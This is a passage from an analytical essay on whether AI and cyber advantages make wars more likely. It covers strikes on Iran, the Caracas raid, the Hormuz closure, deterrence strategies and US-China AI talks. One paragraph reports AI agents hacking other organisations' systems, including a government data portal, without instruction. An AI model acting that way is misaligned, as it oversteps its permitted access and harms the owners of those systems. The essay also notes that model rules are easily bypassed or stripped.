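Ukraine also had help that reduced the gap. It moved government data to servers abroad, foreign companies helped it find intruders in its networks, and Starlink satellite terminals replaced some of its lost connections. Years of Russian attacks had also given its defenders practice. Russia was stronger in cyberspace than Ukraine alone, but probably not than Ukraine and American technology companies together. A state without such help might have suffered much more.

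### The twelve-day war of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. It hit nuclear sites and missile bases, and killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed two days later. The Associated Press reported that Israeli intelligence used AI to sort through large amounts of data and choose targets. General Dan Caine, the top American officer, named Cyber Command among the organisations that supported the American bombing but did not explain what it did.

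Hackers calling themselves Predatory Sparrow, whom many experts link to Israel, said they had destroyed data at an Iranian state bank. They also took about $90 million from an Iranian cryptocurrency exchange and sent it to addresses where nobody could recover it. The attacks were costly for Iran, but they had little effect on whether bombs reached the nuclear sites.

AI and cyber tools probably made the 2025 attack on Iran more accurate, but the case that they caused it is much weaker. The capability gap cannot by itself explain why war began in 2025, because the United States and Israel were already far ahead of Iran in cyberspace in 2015, when Washington agreed to the nuclear deal, and in 2019, when Trump called off an air strike.

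Other things had changed more recently. Israel had destroyed much of Iran's air defence in October 2024 and badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia Iran had counted on to retaliate. Israeli leaders also said that Iran was getting close to a nuclear weapon. Either an opportunity that might not last or fear of a nuclear-armed Iran could have led Israel to attack.

Iran could not protect its airspace, but it fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel and killed about 30 people. After the ceasefire, international inspectors could not account for Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium. Israel and the United States had won almost every engagement, yet they went to war with it again eight months later.

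### The raid on Caracas

On 3 January 2026, American forces flew into Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump said that the city's lights had gone out "due to a certain expertise we have". General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Cyber Command, Space Command and other agencies had combined different measures to open a path for the raid. Many news reports concluded that hackers had blacked out the capital.

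CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes photographs and videos of serious damage to at least three electrical substations, including what look like large bullet holes. Specialists who examined the images said this damage alone could explain the blackout. A Venezuelan engineer told CyberScoop that only a few areas lost power, for a couple of hours. An outage caused only by hackers would probably have ended within minutes.

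Cyber Command may still have helped. According to SecurityWeek, unnamed officials told the New York Times that the United States had used cyber weapons to turn off the power. Hackers could have briefly shut down part of the grid while aircraft approached, and the physical attacks could then have prevented a quick repair. The hackers could also have spent months learning which substations mattered most. But when CyberScoop published its account, neither the Pentagon nor Cyber Command had confirmed that a cyberattack caused the outage.

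Even if a cyberattack did cause the blackout, it may be weak evidence of American skill. RUSI notes that Venezuela's grid had been failing for years and depended on a single dam for most of its electricity. Mark Montgomery, a retired American admiral, told CyberScoop that the grid was an easy cyber target. Nobody outside the two governments knows how many of the country's air defences worked.

RUSI concludes that cyber operations could support the raid but not replace the forces that disabled the air defences and seized Maduro. It sees access to Venezuelan oil as one of the main reasons for the operation, and that motive did not depend on a cyber lead. The United States had also been building up forces nearby and seizing tankers for weeks before the raid. A cyber lead might have made the raid look less risky to the people who approved it, but there is no public evidence of how they judged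 that risk.

Venezuela could do almost nothing to stop the raid, but its government survived the loss of its president. Washington then had to deal with the vice president, Delcy Rodríguez. Within days Trump announced that Venezuela would hand over up to 50 million barrels of oil, but the state oil company said it was still negotiating. The raid achieved its immediate aim because capturing one man did not require the United States to control the country.

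### Iran in 2026

Eight weeks after the raid, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. This time officials gave cyber operations a prominent place in their accounts of the war. The Record's *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says* reports Caine saying that Cyber Command and Space Command were among the "first movers". He said their attacks on Iranian communications prepared the way for the bombing that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Defense One's *Cyber, Space Commands were among 'first movers' in strikes on Iran* (2026) quotes his claim that these operations had left Iran "without the ability to see, coordinate or respond effectively".

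Caine gave Breaking Defense (2026) and other reporters no details of what Cyber Command had done. Diálogo Américas (2026) republished an article from Space Command's magazine that describes forces in orbit as striking first in the war. Both commands have an interest in looking important, especially when they ask for money. According to the editor's note to Williams's *Digital Domains Are the New Battlefield* (2026), the cyber side of the war is one of the hardest parts to observe from outside. Outsiders cannot tell how much the hackers contributed, though they can confirm that American bombs reached their targets.

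The bombing itself was effective. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Space Command Among 'First Movers' in Strikes Against Iran*, the first targets included command centres, missile sites and the compound where Khamenei was meeting his advisers. A short interruption of radar and communications should help most in a surprise attack on a country's leaders.

The claim that Iran could not respond effectively was proved wrong within days. The day after Caine's briefing, The Daily Perspective's *Pentagon's Cyber Warriors Take Centre Stage in Iran Operation* (2026) reported the drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. Iran's forces could launch drones at large buildings whose locations they already knew without an intact national command network. Local commanders could act on orders they had received before the war.

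RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* asks whether cyber operations are useful mainly for opening an attack or can also sustain a longer campaign. Former officials told Breaking Defense that they expected Cyber Command to turn to gathering intelligence and save some of its tools for important moments. If most tools work only once, saving some would be sensible, but the attacker's cyber advantage would also have been largest on the first day, and Iran would have had to survive until it shrank.

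The lead's influence on the decision is harder to judge than in 2025, because the AI systems were much better. Maven and Claude reportedly produced targets quickly, which could have made a large air campaign look more manageable and so more attractive. But the same leaders had just fought Iran in June with fewer such tools, and had removed a president in Caracas in one night. Either experience could have encouraged them more than any software did. Until officials publish records of their discussions, the evidence supports only the claim that AI affected the speed and scale of the attack.

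### The Strait of Hormuz

Iran's most effective response was to close the Strait of Hormuz to most traffic, which did not depend on advanced technology. Before the war, about a fifth of the world's oil passed through the strait, a narrow stretch of water along Iran's southern coast. Iran was still attacking tankers there in late November.

A weak state can close a strait without controlling it, because shipowners compare the profit from a voyage with the risk of losing the ship. Suppose a tanker and its oil are worth $250 million and the owner would earn $5 million from the trip. A 2% chance of losing both cancels the expected profit, even without counting the danger to the crew. If Iran had 1,000 drones and missiles near the coast and the United States destroyed 95% of them, the remaining 50 could still make the risk much higher than 2%.

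The United States therefore had to find nearly every weapon, while Iran only had to hit a ship occasionally. Better AI helps with the search, but small drones are easy to hide in garages and tunnels and cheap to replace. Disarming a nuclear power poses a similar problem, since a few surviving weapons are enough to defeat the purpose of the attack. The number of targets destroyed is a poor guide to whether a tanker can pass safely.

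The closure of the Strait of Hormuz also fits Arreguín-Toft's argument about mismatched strategies. The United States attacked Iran's armed forces and leaders directly, while Iran put pressure on the world economy. Economic tools are a form of indirect strategy, according to an article from the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, and a weaker side can gain leverage by holding out. As the strait stayed closed, more countries outside the fighting had a reason to want the war to end.

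Few other states could copy this. Venezuela has no comparable hold over world trade, which is one reason the United States could attack it and suffer so little harm in return. Iran's geography gave it a way to retaliate that no opponent's advantage in software could remove. A landlocked country with the same army would have had much less leverage.

For decades Iranian leaders had threatened to close the Strait of Hormuz, so American planners knew about the danger, but the threat did not prevent the attack. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether leaders in Washington believed the first strikes would leave Iran unable to close the strait, or expected a closure and thought the war worth it anyway. In the first case, confidence in their own superiority helped cause the war.

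## Ways to reduce temptation and fear

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes three strategies for averting attacks on a country's AI industry. A state can threaten to punish an attacker, protect its AI so that an attack would probably fail, or reassure its rivals so that they have less reason to attack. Threats of punishment can fail, as when the United States and Israel attacked Iran despite its threat to close the Strait of Hormuz. The same strategies apply to armies, power grids and other targets that a state with a large cyber or AI lead might be tempted to hit.

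### Making attacks less likely to succeed

A government can shoot down incoming missiles, hide or strengthen its data centres, or spread the work over so many sites that losing one matters little. These measures work without anyone having to believe a promise or a threat. But the defender pays for most of them in advance, and the attacker can choose whatever remains unprotected, for example by having a spy bribe an engineer at a data centre with thick walls.

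Mueller adds that protection deters only if the attacker loses something by attacking. Suppose that a rival would gain 50 from disabling a data centre and lose 1 by launching a cyberattack. If better security cuts the chance of success from 50% to 4%, the average gain is still 2, which exceeds the loss. If launching a missile strike would instead lose the rival 5, the strike would stop being worthwhile once its chance of success fell below 10%. Good defences may therefore stop air strikes but not cyberattacks.

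Fast patching removes flaws that a leading state might otherwise exploit. Anthropic helped with this by sharing Mythos with defenders, and in June 2026 it extended access to another 150 organisations in fifteen countries (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Finding flaws faster helps only if people also install patches faster, because a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Faster patching may also increase sabotage for a while, since it gives states a reason to use their cyber tools before patches make them useless.

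Allies and middle powers have less to fear from a capability gap if they can use the leader's defensive AI, but the leader can withdraw access. In June 2026, US export controls required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, according to ASPI's *US export control on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). That same month, the United States and its four closest intelligence partners jointly warned that advanced AI would probably increase cyber risks within months, as Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) reports. Countries that take this warning seriously have good reason to want defences that the United States cannot withdraw.

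Mueller also counts attacks on the rival's weapons as protection. Such attacks could start the war they are meant to prevent, and they would confirm the rival's suspicions.

### Making attacks costlier

Threats of punishment can be cheaper than protection, because the United States and China already pay for large armed forces. Mueller thinks those forces probably discourage any attack big enough to cripple either country's AI industry. Smaller attacks are harder to deter because nobody would believe a threat of nuclear war over a damaged cooling system.

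Retaliating only against the attacker's AI may not be enough either, because a state that is losing the race might be willing to sacrifice its own weaker AI industry to destroy its rival's. A government can announce exactly which attacks it will punish, but the rival then learns which attacks will go unpunished.

Covert attacks are the hardest to deter. If sabotage would benefit the attacker by 10 units and retaliation would harm it by 40, the threat works only if the attacker thinks there is more than a one in four chance that the victim will identify it and respond. Doubling the punishment to 80 would lower the necessary chance to one in eight, but the victim would be less likely to retaliate so severely on uncertain evidence. Better methods of tracing attacks avoid this problem. Mueller considers them desirable under all three strategies because they strengthen threats without making anyone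 else less safe.

AI complicates tracing, because investigators may identify the system that broke into a network without knowing whether anyone ordered it to. OpenAI's agents have hacked into other organisations' systems, including an Australian government data portal, without being told to. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says that if something similar happened between the United States and China, it is unclear how either could convince the other that it was an accident.

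### Making attacks less necessary

Protection and punishment do not ease the fear of a government that expects to lose everything by waiting. Reassurance is meant to make waiting more attractive. Mueller's examples include joint AI development, openness about military plans, and deliberately leaving one's own AI industry open to attack, as mutual assured AI malfunction requires. Rewards work best when they continue only while the other side behaves well, because a state that has already received its whole reward has no reason to keep the bargain.

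The three strategies can undermine one another. A state cannot fully protect its data centres while also leaving them exposed to reassure a rival. Sharing technology may reduce hostility but makes the rival stronger. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the US promised to use AI agents for "network defense and disruption", according to *When AI runs the operations* by Kraprayoon and Ee. A rival that reads this cannot know whether a new American system is meant for defence or disruption.

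Spare capacity and backup sites have few such drawbacks, since they help a state survive an attack but not launch one. Mueller also advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. He admits that AI companies, which attract investment by making large claims, influence public expectations more than the US government does. The government has not tried very hard to temper those expectations, either. After meeting President Xi Jinping in November 2026, Trump again told reporters that whoever wins the AI race wins.

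### Promising not to use a decisive advantage

The most detailed plan for reassurance is *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Liam Patell and Oliver Guest, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and at IAPS. They examine how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. They call such a threat "trampling". They don't consider proposals to avoid gaining the advantage in the first place. Reassuring rivals would serve the United States' own interests, because a preventive war against it would be disastrous for it even if it won.

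Two problems make the promise hard to believe. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that would restrain the United States today might have no effect on a country with overwhelming power. The second, the type shift problem, is that even if American leaders sincerely intend to hold back now, they could change their minds once domination became easy, or voters could replace them.

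In Patell and Guest's model, a rival must decide whether to attack before the United States gains its advantage, without knowing whether American leaders are restrained or aggressive. Suppose that each side would lose 10 in a preventive war and that domination would be worth 100 to aggressive leaders. The United States might try to prove its good intentions by spending 5 on a gesture. Restrained leaders would spend 5 to avoid losing 10, but aggressive leaders would be even more willing to do so, because avoiding the war would also give them a chance to gain 100. The rival therefore cannot tell from the gesture which kind of leaders it faces.

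A large enough penalty for breaking the promise would remove the incentive to break it. Aggressive leaders gain 100 by breaking their word, so a penalty of 20 still leaves them 80 ahead, but a penalty of 100 or more leaves them no reason to do it. Both kinds of leader would accept such a penalty to avoid war, so the rival still would not learn which kind it faced, but it could rely on the promise either way. A penalty that large is hard to find. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, or that other countries could punish a state with a decisive advantage.

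The rival's doubts make it easier to reassure. Suppose it rates the harm of being trampled at 100 and the harm of war at 10. It then attacks only if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 10%. It might see a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then get one, and a 50% chance that American leaders would use it. Multiplied together, these give a 12.5% chance of being trampled, so it attacks. If the United States persuades it that the last chance is only 30%, the total falls to 7.5% and it waits. The American promise of restraint also has to last only until the rival expects to catch up.

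### From laws to locked weapons

Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest measures that the United States could begin soon:

- **Diplomacy.** Regular talks give rivals some evidence about American aims, and show the United States whether its promises are convincing anyone.
- **Rules for AI models.** Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave.
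- **Appointments.** Presidents could choose military and political leaders with a record of restraint.
- **Oversight of secret weapons.** The Pentagon could stop using the special status that keeps some programmes from all but a few members of Congress.
- **War powers.** Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike.

Loopholes could make the last measure almost useless. One earlier bill defined a significant armed conflict partly as a combat operation "involving members of the armed forces" that lasts more than a week. An attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. Covert action would be another loophole, because presidents can already delay telling Congress about secret operations.

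Patell and Guest also consider stronger measures that nobody has tried. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. It could build "active shields", weapons that fire only after an enemy attacks. Or it could install a device that would cut the power to its military data centres if it struck first. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal had a loosely similar mechanism, under which UN sanctions returned automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended.

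An active shield has to detect attacks, but its owner could fake one to unlock the weapons, and an enemy could hide a real one to keep them locked. A missile that switches itself off over a particular country is simpler because it only has to track its own location. The rival would still have to be sure that the United States had no large stock of ordinary missiles.

Patell and Guest acknowledge other weaknesses. Inspectors would have to confirm that no hidden data centre was training an unrestricted model. Users can often get around a model's rules, and anyone with the model's files can easily remove those rules. A harmless research model might invent something that made a good weapon. New oversight of AI weapons could even alarm rivals, who might take it as a sign that such weapons were nearly ready. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept the strongest measures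 today, and they do not claim that restraint is the best way to prevent a war.

The modest measures also depend on reputation, which Mueller says changes slowly and follows actions more than words. In the first two months of 2026 the United States seized one country's president and helped kill another's supreme leader. After that, appointing a few cautious officials would not soon reassure other states, at least those without nuclear weapons.

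### Why ordinary arms control fits AI badly

A treaty limiting each side's AI would reduce both temptation and fear, but each would want to check that the other was obeying it. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian versions look alike and it is used in much of the economy and the armed forces.

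Nuclear technology is easier to control than AI because it sits mostly in special facilities. An inspector who visits a nuclear power station learns little about the host's tanks or aircraft. To check how a country uses its AI models, an inspector might need to see their code, their training data and the systems that run on them, which would expose commercial secrets and military weaknesses. More limited inspections would make cheating easy. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

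They suggest keeping AI weapons distinguishable from civilian machines instead. Without some effort, AI will make this harder. An uncrewed cargo ship could carry hidden missile launchers, and uncrewed warships don't need the cabins that make crewed ones easy to recognise. But governments can influence how weapons look. In the 1960s the superpowers' long-range missiles and space rockets stood on similar launch sites. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in remote underground silos to protect them, which also made the missiles easy to tell apart from space rockets.

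Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of the leading AI states and companies to set common standards. The standards might require military AI to carry a digital watermark, use special chips, run on separate networks or record its decisions in a form people can follow. Members would audit one another and sell military AI only to countries that adopted the same rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporters, applied similar pressure by keeping India from buying sensitive nuclear technology until 2008.

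Companies might join to win government contracts, get help paying for compliance or avoid losing customers. The American chemical industry supported the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because staying outside could have cost it $600 million a year in sales.

The cartel would make weapons easier to count without limiting them. This could reduce the false optimism and false suspicion that come from not knowing a rival's strength, and it would leave room for real limits later. A state could still cheat by leaving the watermark off. Vaynman and Volpe accept that the plan works only if cheating brings a small, brief advantage and the first state to reach AGI cannot use it to eliminate its rivals. The cartel is therefore least likely to survive if AGI could give one state that power, which is the situation people fear most.

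They also assumed in 2025 that companies would announce their breakthroughs. By late 2026 the leading companies had stronger models that they had not released, so rivals can see less of the companies' progress than the plan requires.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The Chinese side treated runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser at the time of the talks, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as a trap (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to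 talk*, 2026). But in November 2024 the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

Mythos revived the talks, and in May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to begin a new dialogue between their governments (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). After their Washington summit in September, both governments published nearly identical texts that set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, scheduled another exchange for November and promised a communication channel for AI incidents (quoted in ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The passages on AI do not define an incident or require either side to report one.

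On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans for the United States and China to exchange views on testing advanced models and keeping them under human control. He did not say whether the two countries' channel for AI incidents was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first need a way to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents to share.

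Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for cooperation to keep AI always under human control. Bessent went further on television the next day, saying the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes. A later Voice of America report found no mention of this agreement in the written statements released after the talks. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but did not say what they were.

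Bessent's wording leaves the rule's scope unclear. He mentioned both "any military decisions", which would include a drone choosing its target, and "major" operations, which might not. Neither version would have prevented the attacks on Caracas or Iran, which human leaders ordered. An incident channel could do more, by helping a government explain that a rogue AI agent's actions were not an act of war. But it only addresses mistakes about a rival's intentions, so it would not help a state whose fear of its rival is justified.

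### Whether a democratic lead keeps the peace

Bessent argues that American companies must stay ahead because their AI is the best defence against attacks that use Chinese models. A broader version of this argument holds that a lead is safe when the state that has it is a democracy largely satisfied with the existing order. Such a state has little to gain from war, and its strength discourages states that want to change the order by force.

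The bargaining model supports this up to a point, since a satisfied state's lead keeps the peace until it becomes too large. Suppose that A, the satisfied state, holds 80 of a territory worth 100, B holds 20, and war would cost each of them 10. At equal strength, war is worth 40 to B, twice what it holds, so B is tempted to attack. If A's chance of winning is between 70% and 90%, neither can gain by fighting. Above 90%, A is tempted to attack, because war is worth more to it than the 80 it already holds.

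Chip export controls are the main way the United States tries to keep its lead. Supporters see them as a way to limit a rival's military AI without threatening force. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules, including those on renting advanced chips in overseas data centres. Bessent says China is "probably many years behind" in making its own advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

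Opponents reply that the controls increase the fear that leads to preventive war. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 after Washington cut off its oil. The comparison is imperfect, since China can still make its own AI chips and has ordered few of the second-tier chips that Washington lets it buy. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times (2026) expect further restrictions to make Chinese companies more self-sufficient. If so, the United States would lose goodwill and gain only a temporary lead. Vaynman and Volpe also doubt that controls can contain AI, because DeepSeek built competitive models despite them.

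A lead can make talks easier or harder. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead made him more willing to discuss AI safety with China. Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any agreement. That belief also gives China a reason to compete instead of attacking, and export controls that greatly widened the gap might remove that reason.

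The claim that democracies use their superiority peacefully has mixed support. In Craig's data, democracies started fewer cyber incidents than other states. But the United States fought more often after the Soviet collapse left it without an equal. An American lead may well discourage a Chinese attack on Taiwan, but a small state on bad terms with Washington has less reason to be reassured by it.
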